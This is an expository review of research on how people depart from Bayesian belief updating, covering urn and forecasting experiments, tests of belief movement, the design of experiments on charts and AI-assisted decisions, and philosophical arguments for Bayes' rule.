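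The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) have a related explanation, which they call cognitive uncertainty. People who aren't sure that their answer is right stay close to where they started. With a 50% prior, that pulls answers towards the middle of the scale. Enke and Graeber measure this uncertainty by asking people how sure they are that the best possible answer is close to their own.

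On its own, this predicts that people update too little on weak evidence as well as strong. Augenblick and colleagues think Enke and Graeber's account applies when people are unsure which way the evidence points, and their own applies when the direction is obvious. In the 2024 follow-up, people who said they were less sure of their answers seemed to show the pattern in the table more strongly, though the estimate was slightly less than two standard errors from zero. The pattern was more clearly linked to how much people's reactions varied from one question to the next.

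How people depart from Bayes' rule also depends on the question they are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave participants the same information and asked for two judgments. People under-reacted when they judged which underlying state was true, and over-reacted when they forecast future outcomes. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, try to explain both tendencies by limits on attention and processing. In their model, people first simplify the problem, giving too much weight to whatever stands out, and then reason imprecisely about the simplified version.

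Some of these departures could be good reasoning from rough estimates. Augenblick and colleagues derive their formula by assuming a Bayesian who can only roughly estimate how strong the evidence is and allows for that. This person's answer is wrong by the standard of someone who can calculate that strength exactly, but it may be the best they can do.

### When a different model makes the answer correct

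A Bayesian's answer depends on how they think the evidence arose. Suppose a source that is right 80% of the time reports that a claim is true. Someone who started at 50% and accepts that figure should move to 80%. Another user, who also started at 50% but thinks there is an even chance that the source reports at random, expects it to be right 65% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) and should move only to 65%. A researcher who assumed 80% would estimate this user's c as 0.45 and describe them as conservative, even though they followed Bayes' rule exactly.

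Distrust of this kind can explain under-reaction but not the over-reaction to the 51% decks, because allowing for a chance that reports are random always weakens the evidence.

It can, however, make people look stubborn. Suppose the distrustful user starts out 90% sure of the claim. They should trust the source more if its report supports the claim and less if it contradicts it.

| Report | Chance that the source is a genuine one | Belief in the claim | Belief if the source were certainly 80% accurate |
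|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| The claim is true | 60% | 94% | 97% |
| The claim is false | 34% | 83% | 69% |

After an unwelcome report, the user's confidence drops by 7 points instead of 21, and the user thinks less of the source. Both responses follow from Bayes' rule, though they look like bias, because a report that contradicts something very probable is more likely to have come from a bad source.

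To tell reasonable distrust from self-serving distrust, a researcher needs a case in which the message gives no evidence about its source's reliability. Michael Thaler, one of the researchers behind the card experiments, designed such a case. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) describes it in a review of this research. Participants guessed the answers to politically charged questions, or their own performance on a task. A source that was either always right or always wrong then told them that the truth was higher or lower than their guess.

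If someone's guess is the number they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below, they should expect the message "higher" equally often from a reliable source and an unreliable one. A Bayesian's trust in the source therefore shouldn't change after the message. Participants nevertheless trusted messages more when the messages favoured their own party or performance. The distrust in the table can't explain that result.

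Another experiment in Qiao's review, by Liang (2025), found that people respond less to reports from sources whose accuracy is uncertain than to reports from sources whose accuracy is known. If the average accuracy is the same, this departs from Bayes' rule, which prescribes the same response to a single report in both cases. People may therefore distrust uncertain sources more than Bayes' rule justifies.

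### Moving in opposite directions

In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder, and each side reported becoming more convinced of its own view. Many psychologists took this polarization as proof of irrationality. In 2014 Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp argued that polarization can be consistent with Bayes' rule. They used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how beliefs depend on one another, to work out when it is consistent.

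If two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, they have the same likelihood ratio, so Bayes' rule requires them to update in the same direction. They can update in opposite directions only if they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means, such as whether the source is honest.

Suppose a source is either honest and right 80% of the time, or slanted and wrong 80% of the time. Anna is 60% sure of a claim and 80% sure that the source is honest. Ben is 40% sure of the claim and 20% sure that the source is honest. The source reports that the claim is true. For Anna, the chance of this report is 68% if the claim is true and 32% if it is false. For Ben, the figures are reversed. By Bayes' rule, Anna should move from 60% to 76%, and Ben from 40% to 24%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to 52, even though both have updated correctly.

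The argument shows that polarization alone doesn't prove irrationality, but it doesn't show that real polarization is rational. If researchers can choose which opinions of the source to attribute to Anna and Ben after seeing their answers, they could justify almost any pair of answers. Bowers and Davis made this complaint about Bayesian models in general. Researchers can make the explanation testable by asking people what they think of the source before anyone sees the evidence.

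### Choosing sources that agree with you

Confirmation bias includes a preference for sources likely to support what a person already thinks. In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) argue that this preference can be the best policy for someone who has to choose between two hypotheses and wants to be wrong as rarely as possible.

Their model includes a range of sources with different slants. They plot an example for someone who is 90% sure of a hypothesis.

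| | Neutral source | Best source in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it supports the hypothesis if the hypothesis is true | 69% | 99.8% |
| Chance that it supports the hypothesis if the hypothesis is false | 31% | 82% |
| Belief after support | 95% | 92% |
| Belief after contradiction | 80% | 8% |
| Chance of ending up wrong | 10% | 8.4% |

The neutral source is useless to this person because, whatever it reports, they will still think the hypothesis more likely than not. They will make the same choice and be wrong 10% of the time. The friendly source nearly always agrees with them, but about 2% of the time in this example it disagrees, which is so surprising that they should change their choice.

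As the person's confidence rises, the best source moves closer to their view, and at 50% it is neutral. Brody and colleagues also show that if someone keeps choosing sources this way, their chance of error falls exponentially with the number of sources. The person also has very little to remember. In the example, either report leaves them 92% sure of one side or the other, so only the latest report and the number of reports so far matter.

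This justifies reading a friendly newspaper but not dismissing it on the rare day when it disagrees, because a reader who did that would lose the whole benefit. The argument also depends heavily on which sources are available. If a newspaper always backed its owner's view, its agreement with a reader who shared that view would be worthless, because it would agree whether or not the view was true.

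Brody and colleagues derive the range of sources from quantum probability, a generalisation of ordinary probability in which some pairs of observations have no joint distribution. If we accept the accuracies in the table, ordinary Bayesian arithmetic gives its figures for a single source. This calculation doesn't show whether real newspapers have accuracies like these.

### Wanting one answer to be true

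Money or pride can make people prefer one answer, even though the preference isn't evidence for it. Qiao tested how this affects people who have two competing explanations for what they see. Each of two carts had an urn X and an urn Y, which held purple and orange balls in different proportions. The computer chose X or Y with a stated probability, chose a cart at random, and drew a ball from the chosen urn on that cart. Participants saw only the ball's colour and estimated the probability that the computer had chosen X.

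Suppose X and Y are equally likely and the ball is purple.

| | Purple balls in urn X | Purple balls in urn Y | Overall chance of purple | Probability of X after a purple ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 30% | 90% | 60% | 25% |
| Cart B | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

A Bayesian averages over both carts. Purple then has a 55% chance from either urn, so the answer stays at 50%. A person who follows what Qiao calls the best-fit rule picks the cart that makes purple most likely, cart A, and answers 25%.

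A mild preference can have a large effect if it changes which story someone believes. Suppose a person wants X to be true, and so treats whatever they see as 1.5 times as likely under X as it really is. The Bayesian's answer rises from 50% to 60%. The best-fit person's answer jumps from 25% to 86%, because cart B now seems to explain the purple ball better than cart A.

In the experiment, each participant faced the same nine problems three times with equal payments for X and Y, and three times with a higher payment if X was true. Based on the answers with equal payments, Qiao classified over 60% of participants as Bayesian and about 17% as best-fit. The others hardly moved from the prior. The higher payment raised the stated probability of X by 1.7 percentage points overall, 8.4 points among the best-fit participants and 0.5 points among the Bayesians.

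The share of people classified as best-fit depends on the statistical model. When Qiao let the amount of random error differ between types of participant, the share rose to about a third, but the types still responded differently to payment. Aina and Schneider (2025) ran a similar experiment without the payments and found that the best-fit rule was the most common one. Their participants saw what each explanation predicted, which may have made it easier to choose one and forget the other.

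Unlike distrust of a source, the effect of payment can't be justified by Bayes' rule, because the payments didn't affect which urn the computer chose and participants knew the probabilities. But the effect was small for most people.

### A test that doesn't need the likelihood

Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know how strong a piece of evidence was or what someone thought of its source. Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019; journal version 2021) gives a test that needs only the person's stated probabilities over time. A Bayesian changes their mind only by learning something, so on average their uncertainty should fall by as much as their beliefs move.

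Augenblick and Rabin measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in belief. They measure the uncertainty of a belief p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

To prove this, let p be the current belief and q the belief after the next piece of evidence. A Bayesian's average q must equal p, since someone who expected to become more confident should be more confident already. The average of (q − p)² is therefore the average of q² minus p². The average fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q), which is also the average of q² minus p² because q averages p.

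Augenblick and Rabin illustrate it with someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance that both are heads.

| Tosses | Beliefs | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 0.25 × 0.75 to zero. Someone who overreacted to the first head by jumping to 70% would have an average movement of about 0.28, or 48% too much.

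Over many cases, a researcher can learn whether users were right to distrust a source, without asking them about it, by comparing their average belief movement with their initial uncertainty. In the example of the source that may report at random, users start at 50%, so their initial uncertainty is 0.25, and their average movement should equal this if the truth later comes out. If the source is right 65% of the time, the user who stopped at 65% has an average movement of 0.25, while the user who trusted the source and went to 80% has 0.34, which is 36% too much. If the source is right 80% of the time, the trusting user has 0.25 and the distrustful one has 0.205, which is 18% too little.

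Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than they should have under Bayes' rule, and those whose beliefs moved too much on one event tended to do the same on others. Prices on a large sports betting exchange roughly passed the test.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler later grouped such data by the time left before the result, since news usually matters more as the result gets closer. In betting on about 260,000 sporting events and in some 20 years of prices for options on the American stock market, beliefs generally moved too much early on. Near the end, this excess shrank or beliefs moved too little, as in the basketball experiment.

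The most extreme result is from Brown and Chan (2025), who found in *How Much Can I Make?* that Americans' wage expectations moved more than five times as much as the fall in their uncertainty justified. Random error in survey answers also counts as movement, and people's answers to the same question can vary a good deal within minutes. But Brown and Chan concluded from simulations that such error was unlikely to explain the whole gap.

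The test has several blind spots:

- It cannot detect any mistake that starts from a belief of exactly 50%. Someone who always went from 50% to 75%, whatever the evidence, would have a movement of 1/16 and a fall in uncertainty of 1/16.
- It cannot separate over-reaction from base-rate neglect, because both produce too much movement. Under-reaction and a tendency to cling to the prior both produce too little.
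- Opposite mistakes can cancel out. Someone who over-reacts to weak evidence and under-reacts to strong evidence could pass overall, which is why Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler looked at early and late movements separately.
- A single person's record can show too much movement but never too little, since a Bayesian may drift to certainty in many tiny steps.

The test also assumes that the person's starting belief is accurate on average. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to events that happen 30% of the time, and then learns each result. Their average movement is 0.25 and their initial uncertainty is 0.09, so they fail the test badly even though they updated correctly on each result. A failure may therefore mean a poor prior instead of poor updating.

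For a quantity such as the dementia rate, the researcher needs to measure the spread of people's beliefs as well as their best guess, because the expected squared change in the mean should equal the expected fall in the variance. Someone with the Beta(2,10) prior who is about to see 158 residents' records should expect their best guess to shift by about 10 percentage points. But in most chart studies everyone sees the same data. If the figure is surprising, every participant who follows Bayes' rule will move more than expected, and recruiting more participants won't correct for this. A fair test would need many charts on many topics, with results that participants had no systematic reason to misjudge.

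## What an experiment must tell people before it can call them biased

Some researchers think that studies of charts and AI advice should give participants the prior, as the urn experiments do. Participants learn how often each outcome occurs, so they don't have to draw a distribution. They then look at some evidence and make a choice that earns or loses points.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can justifiably call participants biased for doing worse than an ideal reasoner only if that reasoner could have found the best choice from the same instructions and display. A revised version appeared in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*.

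### The parts of a decision problem

Hullman and colleagues say a researcher has to specify five things, and they illustrate them with a study in which people decide whether to book a flight.

| Part | Meaning | In the flight study |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain state | The fact that the person doesn't know | Whether the flight will be late |
| Signal | The information the person sees | Details of the flight and an AI forecast |
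| Data-generating model | How often each signal occurs with each state | How often flights are late, and how often the forecast is right |
| Action | What the person can choose | Book or decline |
| Scoring rule | The reward for each action in each state | Money won or lost |

The data-generating model contains both the prior and the likelihood. It gives the probability of every combination of signal and state, and adding up the probabilities of the combinations in which the flight is late gives the prior probability of a delay. An ideal reasoner updates that prior by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected score. The choice is judged by its expected score, so someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely has chosen well even if the day stays dry.

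Participants can lose points relative to this reasoner in four ways:

- prior loss, from starting with a different prior
- receiver loss, from misreading the display
- updating loss, from combining the prior and the signal badly
- optimization loss, from choosing an action that doesn't suit their own beliefs, or from a slip or lapse of attention

Participants may also have misunderstood the instructions, so a test for any of these losses partly tests whether they understood the task.

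### Booking a flight

Suppose that booking earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late, while declining loses 50 cents if it is on time and earns 80 cents if it is late. If p is the probability of a delay, the average rewards are

booking: 0.5(1 − p) − p = 0.5 − 1.5p

declining: −0.5(1 − p) + 0.8p = −0.5 + 1.3p

Booking and declining are equally good when p is about 36%, so an ideal reasoner books below that threshold and declines above it. Under a simpler rule, where every mistake costs 50 cents, the threshold is 50%.

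Hullman and colleagues imagine a study that uses the simpler rule. In it, researchers tell 500 people that the AI is 80% accurate and show them its forecasts for 20 flights, with its confidence in each. Half the participants also see an explanation of each forecast. This half follows wrong forecasts more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations make people rely too much on AI.

The researchers never said how often flights are late. Suppose the forecast is right 80% of the time for both late and punctual flights, so a forecast of a delay has a likelihood ratio of 4. The best response to that forecast still depends on what share of flights are late.

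| Share of flights that are late | Chance of delay after a forecast of delay | Best choice if every mistake costs 50 cents | Best choice under the uneven payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | Book | Book |
| 15% | 41% | Book | Decline |
| 30% | 63% | Decline | Decline |

Someone who books despite the warning may be making the best possible choice or wasting money. The AI's confidence isn't enough to tell which, because participants don't know whether the figure applies to this particular forecast or to all forecasts about similar flights. The researchers could give the chance that each forecast is right, and then participants wouldn't need to know the delay rate. They could also show a set of past flights with the forecasts and the results.

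Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, they can still conclude that explanations changed what people did, but not that either group used the forecasts badly.

Full information is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee a worthwhile study. In another of Hullman and colleagues' examples, people look at election forecasts and decide whether to vote. They win money if their candidate wins a simulated election that ignores their votes. If voting is free, nothing they do affects their pay. If the researchers add a cost for voting and explain the simulation, the best choice is never to vote, so turnout would measure only how many people were confused.

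### What 39 studies told their participants

To see how often researchers meet the condition, Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021. Seven dealt with perceptions or tastes, such as reactions to film recommendations. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, for example that people relied too much or too little on the AI.

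Only 10 of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information to identify the best choice, and 3 of those did so only in some conditions. Another 25 did not, and the remaining 4 reported too little to tell.

Payment was often a problem too. Fourteen studies paid everyone a flat fee, so a participant who cared only about money did best by finishing quickly. Twenty-five studies scored people by a different rule from the one that determined their pay. Some studies also gave the AI's accuracy on one set of cases and then showed people cases on which it did better or worse, so a participant who noticed would have been right to stop believing the stated figure.

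Two of the review's authors divided the studies between them and discussed only the difficult ones, so most were classified by just one person, who already held the paper's view. The review also doesn't show that participants in the 25 studies reasoned well. They may have been as biased as the researchers claimed, but the experiments couldn't establish it.

### Scores with and without the display

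Even in a fully specified experiment, a raw score means little without a scale. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) builds one from two scores of an ideal reasoner. The rational baseline is its score with the prior alone, and the rational benchmark is its score with the prior and the display. The difference is the value of information, the most anyone could gain on average by looking at the display.

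In their example, someone has to decide each day whether to salt a car park. The expected low temperature is always 5°C, but the spread of the forecast varies, so the chance of freezing is equally likely to be 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%. They lose 100 points if they don't salt and it freezes, and 10 points if they salt and it doesn't. Salting is worthwhile when the chance of freezing is above about 9%.

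Without a forecast, the ideal reasoner knows only that the average chance is 8%, never salts, and loses 7.96 points a day. With a chart that shows the spread, the reasoner salts on the two riskier kinds of day and loses 5.69. The value of information is the difference, 2.27 points a day. A chart that shows only the expected temperature has no value, because that temperature is the same every day.

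A researcher can calculate all this before recruiting anyone. If participants earn $1 a day plus or minus a cent per point, the ideal reasoner earns 92.0 cents without the chart and 94.3 cents with it. Few people would study a chart carefully for an extra 2.3 cents, so poor results might only mean that participants didn't bother.

After the experiment, the researcher can ask why people fell short. Suppose two participants state the chance of freezing. One says 3% on the two safer kinds of day and 8% on the riskier ones. The other says 8% every day. Neither would ever salt if they acted on those figures, so both score −7.96. But the first participant can tell safer days from riskier ones. The real chance averages 13% on the days when that participant says 8%, and a reasoner who knew this would salt on those days and score −5.69.

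Wu, Guo and colleagues call this improved figure the calibrated score, and use it to divide the shortfall:

belief loss = (benchmark − calibrated score) / value of information

optimization loss = (calibrated score − actual score) / value of information

The first participant's shortfall is all optimization loss, because the person understood the information but used it badly. The second participant's shortfall is all belief loss. A designer could help the first by explaining what the figures mean for the decision, and the second by making the chart clearer. If the researcher had recorded only whether people salted, they could not have told the two apart.

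This division is coarser than the four losses in the 2024 paper. Optimization loss includes both bad updating and not knowing a prior that the researcher never supplied, so a participant can have a large optimization loss without making a mistake.

Wu, Guo and colleagues applied the method to two studies. In the first, by Kale and colleagues (2021), people saw charts of a fantasy sports team's predicted scores and decided whether to pay for a new player. They also estimated how likely the team was to score higher with the player than without. Their decisions earned nearly as much as the benchmark, but decisions derived from their stated probabilities would have earned much less. Calibrating the stated probabilities removed most of that gap. People had evidently learned a good deal from the charts but struggled to express it as a probability, so a researcher with only their stated probabilities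 would have underrated what they knew.

In the second study, Fernandes and colleagues (2018) had people use forecasts of bus arrival times to decide when to leave for the stop. They reported that about 80% of decisions made with the best chart earned more than 90% of the highest possible score. Wu, Guo and colleagues found that an ideal reasoner who ignored the charts and always left at the same time would have earned between 90% and 96% of that score, depending on the payoffs, which makes the original result much less impressive.

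The benchmark can also be unrealistic. In the bus study, one group saw only the average arrival time but was held to as high a benchmark as people who saw the full distribution. Every distribution in the experiment had a different average, so an ideal reasoner who knew all the distributions could identify the right one from its average, which no passenger could do.

### Bidding with a dashboard

*Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms*, by Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline (2025), shows what a researcher can learn when the problem is fully specified. Each participant had an item that cost them 85 coins and bid against a computer to sell it. The lowest bid won, and the winner received their bid. A dashboard showed either the chance of winning with each bid or the expected profit, so participants didn't have to guess how the computer would behave. Using the method from the 2023 paper, the researchers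 set the bonus so that the best bids paid 35% more than bidding without using the dashboard.

Suppose the lower bid wins, your cost is 85 coins, and the computer's bids average 100 coins with a standard deviation of 10. A bid of 87 wins 90% of the time and earns 1.8 coins on average. A bid of 99 wins only 54% of the time but earns 7.6 on average. Participants tended to bid close to their cost, as in the bid of 87, and many hardly changed their bids when the competition changed. Charts of expected profit reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Training in auctions where payoffs did not depend on chance improved people's bids in those auctions, but the improvement disappeared when payoffs depended on chance again.

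The researchers attribute this mainly to a preference for sure wins. Some of the shortfall may therefore not be bias, because the scoring rule assumes that people want the highest average profit, and someone who dislikes risk could reasonably accept less. But dislike of risk wouldn't easily explain why so many people ignored changes in the competition.

### Combining one's own judgment with AI advice

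Experiments on AI advice are harder to specify because participants bring their own evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that an AI assistant's usefulness depends on the value of its predictions when combined with the person's own information, whereas accuracy on a standard test measures the value of the predictions alone.

The most detailed study of this kind is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero,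 and fell when it gave an intermediate probability.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used Grether's equation, with the radiologist's own assessment in place of the prior. They estimated weights of 0.88 on that assessment and 0.26 on the AI's evidence. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 20% likely and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4. Bayes' rule gives 50%, but with these weights the radiologist would say 30%.

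Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight would still move in the right direction, so underweighting alone can't explain why its advice sometimes made them less accurate. In the best-fitting model, they also treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both come from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist who has seen the X-ray thinks it 40% likely, and the AI says 30%. The AI's figure is above the 10% base rate, so it looks like evidence for the condition, and under the estimated weights the radiologist goes up to 50%. But if the AI's lower figure is based on the same shadow the radiologist saw, the radiologist should probably go down.

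This experiment probably doesn't meet Hullman and colleagues' condition. The radiologists read about the AI's development and performance, saw 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and had to pass a comprehension test. An ideal reasoner would also need to know how far the AI's errors overlap with the radiologist's own. The researchers estimated this overlap by fitting a machine-learning model to experimental data that the participants didn't have. Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' departures from this ideal as errors in belief updating, but they leave open whether the radiologists broke Bayes' rule or applied it with a mistaken idea of how the AI works.

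Their practical advice holds either way. Unless radiologists learn to combine the two sources better, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* deliberately leaves the AI's reliability unspecified. Across 60,252 pairs of beliefs, people who were nearly certain hardly changed their beliefs when the AI agreed with them and changed them a lot when it disagreed. People with intermediate beliefs changed theirs less than the nearly certain people the AI contradicted. A Bayesian who thought the AI was 99% accurate would show this pattern, falling 79 points from 95% after a contradiction but rising 49 points from 50% after support. A Bayesian who thought it was 80% accurate would show the opposite pattern, falling 12 points and rising 30. We therefore can't tell whether participants updated correctly unless we also know what they believed about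 the AI.

### Where a supplied problem falls short

Participants may not adopt the prior a researcher gives them. Many people neglect stated base rates, and someone who has just spent a night in an airport may not believe that only 10% of flights are late. Hullman and colleagues count this failure as prior loss, which is fair if the instructions are true and the participant has no good reason to doubt them. Researchers can check by asking people to repeat the figure, which is much easier than eliciting a private belief because the right answer is known. They can also let people learn from feedback, but that takes many trials, because if 10% of flights are late, about one participant in eight would see no late flights among 20.

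People also know things that the researcher didn't tell them. Hullman and colleagues handle this by treating a person's unaided judgment as another signal and including it in the data-generating model. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) does this for people judging videos of faces. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided judgments contained 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained 30%. People with AI help therefore did better than people alone, but their judgments contained less than half as much information value as the AI's predictions.

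A more serious difficulty for designers is that real users rarely face a known scoring rule. One traveller may be on the way to a wedding and another may not mind waiting. Hullman and colleagues admit that applying laboratory results to the world is always "a leap of faith", but they deny that vague instructions make an experiment more realistic. Participants guess what the researcher wants instead of bringing their real goals into the laboratory, and their guesses differ. Hullman and colleagues suggest studying what people in a particular setting care about, then giving those goals to new participants as a scoring rule.

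That reply is convincing about bias but less useful for choosing a chart, because the best chart can depend on the payoffs. In the original bus study, the top-ranked chart showed the distribution as 50 dots. In the reanalysis, that chart came fourth under two sets of payoffs and eighth under the third. A designer who doesn't know what users stand to gain or lose can't assume that a laboratory ranking will hold.

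The method doesn't work where there is no ground truth, as with emotional reactions or taste in music. In radiology, where definitive tests often don't exist, Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five specialists, and their results changed little under other definitions of the right answer. A radiologist who noticed something that most of the specialists had missed would still have received a lower accuracy score for it.

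The method also needs a state that varies. If every participant sees the same chart of the same 158 residents, there is no set of cases from which to calculate a baseline, and the ideal reasoner scores the same with and without the chart. Many readers see charts this way, as a single figure about something they already have opinions on. To find out whether those readers updated sensibly, a researcher still has to ask what they believed beforehand.

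## Whether designers should aim at Bayesian updating

A researcher who knows what readers believed beforehand can measure how far they departed from Bayes' rule. Calling that departure a mistake, or building a tool to correct it, also requires a reason to think people should follow the rule. Philosophers have two main arguments that they should. The first is that anyone who plans to update differently will accept bets that are certain to lose money, and the second is that such a person will hold less accurate beliefs than they could have held.

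### A certain loss

Suppose someone thinks a claim E is 50% likely, and that another claim H is 80% likely if E is true. By Bayes' rule, they should be 80% sure of H after learning E, but they will become only 60% sure.

A bookmaker who knows this can offer trades that seem fair to the person at the time. The person pays 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if H is true, and the bookmaker promises a refund if E is false. The person also bets 10 cents on E at even odds. If E turns out to be true, the person values the ticket at 60 cents and sells it back at that price.

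| | E is true | E is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on H | −$0.20 | $0 (refund) |
| Bet on E | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. David Lewis devised the version that works against someone who plans to depart from Bayes' rule, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. If the person planned to move too far, to 90%, instead of not far enough, the bookmaker would reverse the trades. Brian Skyrms later showed that this strategy doesn't work on someone who follows Bayes' rule.

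Chart readers rarely meet such a bookmaker, and they could refuse to bet. Defenders reply that the bets only expose an inconsistency, since the person puts two prices on the same ticket in the same circumstances. David Christensen objected in 1991 that a bookmaker could profit in the same way from a husband and wife who disagree, though neither is irrational for disagreeing. The argument therefore needs a further reason why one person's earlier and later opinions must fit together. It also applies only to people with a plan that the bookmaker can predict, so a reader who overreacts on some days and underreacts on others isn't open to a sure loss of this kind.

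### Less accurate whatever happens

In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued for Bayes' rule from accuracy instead of money. If E is true, the person in the example expects an answer of q to have a squared error of

0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q²

The expected squared error is 0.16 if they answer 80% and 0.20 if they answer 60%, and 80% is the best possible answer. So by their own present opinions, they should plan to move to 80%. The general proof works for any measure of accuracy under which, as with a proper scoring rule, coherent people expect their own beliefs to do better than any others.

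Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, point out two gaps in the argument. First, it covers only what people should plan before they see the evidence. Once they have seen it, their old opinions are out of date, and it isn't obvious that they still have to defer to them. Second, it shows only that breaking the rule is a bad bet by the person's own estimate. Making a bad bet isn't inconsistent, and the bet can still turn out well.

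They therefore compare packages, each consisting of a prior and a plan for updating it. They argue that for any package that breaks Bayes' rule, some other package is more accurate however things turn out. The person in the example gives 40% to E and H together, 10% to E without H, and 50% to E being false. We can measure a package's error by adding up the squared errors over these three possibilities, before and after the person learns whether E is true. A rival who starts with 34%, 17% and 49%, and follows Bayes' rule, moves to 67% for H on learning E.

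| What turns out to be true | Error of the person who moves to 60% | Error of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| E and H | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| E without H | 1.94 | 1.93 |
| Not E | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The rival has a slightly lower error in every row, but it also has a different prior. If the person kept their own prior and moved to 80%, their error would be 2.50 when E is true and H is false, which is worse than before. Consistency requires the prior and the plan to match, but it doesn't settle which of them should change. A tool that treats a reader's stated prior as fixed and corrects only the posterior therefore makes an extra assumption, because the reader might do better to keep the posterior and admit that the prior was a poor guess.

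Philosophers still dispute the details. Nielsen (*Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, 2021) gives a counterexample to one claim in Pettigrew and Briggs's theorem and looks for a sound version of the argument. Michael Rescorla observed that the standard arguments assume that whatever people become certain of is true. In response, Pettigrew (2020) extends both kinds of argument to cases where it may not be. This matters for charts because a reader can be certain of a figure they misread. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (*Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, 2024) doubt that accuracy is the only thing that makes beliefs good as beliefs.

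### Problems too large for the rule

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard axioms for Bayesian decisions in 1954, but he didn't think they fitted every problem. He associated his theory with the proverb "look before you leap", in contrast to "cross that bridge when you come to it". It applies when people can list everything that might happen and decide in advance what to do in each case. He called such a problem a small world, and he thought it would be ridiculous to plan even a picnic this way.

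The economist Ken Binmore argues in *Rational Decisions* (2009) that many Bayesians have forgotten this restriction. In his reading of Savage, a careful person imagines many possible pieces of evidence, asks what they would believe after each, and adjusts the answers until they are consistent. The prior comes out of that process. When evidence arrives, applying Bayes' rule only recovers a judgment the person has already made. A reader who sets a slider in ten seconds has done none of this, so it's much less clear why they should be bound by the rule.

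Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler have argued since the late 2000s that people sometimes have no good reason to choose one prior over another. Schmeidler's example compares a coin that has landed heads half the time in many tosses with a coin that nobody has tested. Someone who follows Savage's axioms and thinks heads and tails equally likely for both coins must be equally willing to bet on either coin. Yet it seems sensible to prefer the tested coin, because its 50% rests on evidence. On this view, a reader who says "I have no idea how common dementia is" may be more rational than one who gives a number when asked.

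Bayesian updating can also mislead readers when the truth is not among the possibilities they consider, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among those possibilities. Suppose a reader considers only two possible dementia rates, 10% and 40%, and thinks them equally likely. The true rate is 25%, and a chart shows 25 cases among 100 residents. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of 40% become about 70 to 1, so the reader ends up almost 99% sure of a rate that is badly wrong. More data of this kind would make the reader even surer.

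Bayesians have replies to each of these points. A reader who has to act can't avoid the question of priors by refusing to state one. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald proved that, under fairly general conditions, any decision method is equivalent to using Bayes' rule with some prior, or to a limit of such methods, unless another method does at least as well in every situation and better in some. Readers who can't choose one prior can use a range of them. They can also set aside some probability for "something else", but this helps less than it seems, because nobody can say how probable the data would be under a possibility that nobody has described.

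### Whether incoherence costs anything

Even if people ought to be coherent in principle, a designer might ask whether incoherence harms them. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig searched the research literature for evidence that people whose judgments or choices are incoherent earn less money, have worse health, are less happy or hold less accurate beliefs, and found very little. They think researchers should judge people by how well they achieve their goals.

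Evidence is lacking partly because few researchers who measure coherence also measure how people's lives turn out. Some evidence does favor coherence. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues reported in 2013 that a group's average forecast became more accurate when they gave more weight to the people whose probabilities were more coherent. This may mean only that careful or knowledgeable people are both more coherent and more accurate. If so, making a careless person's answers coherent would not make that person better informed.

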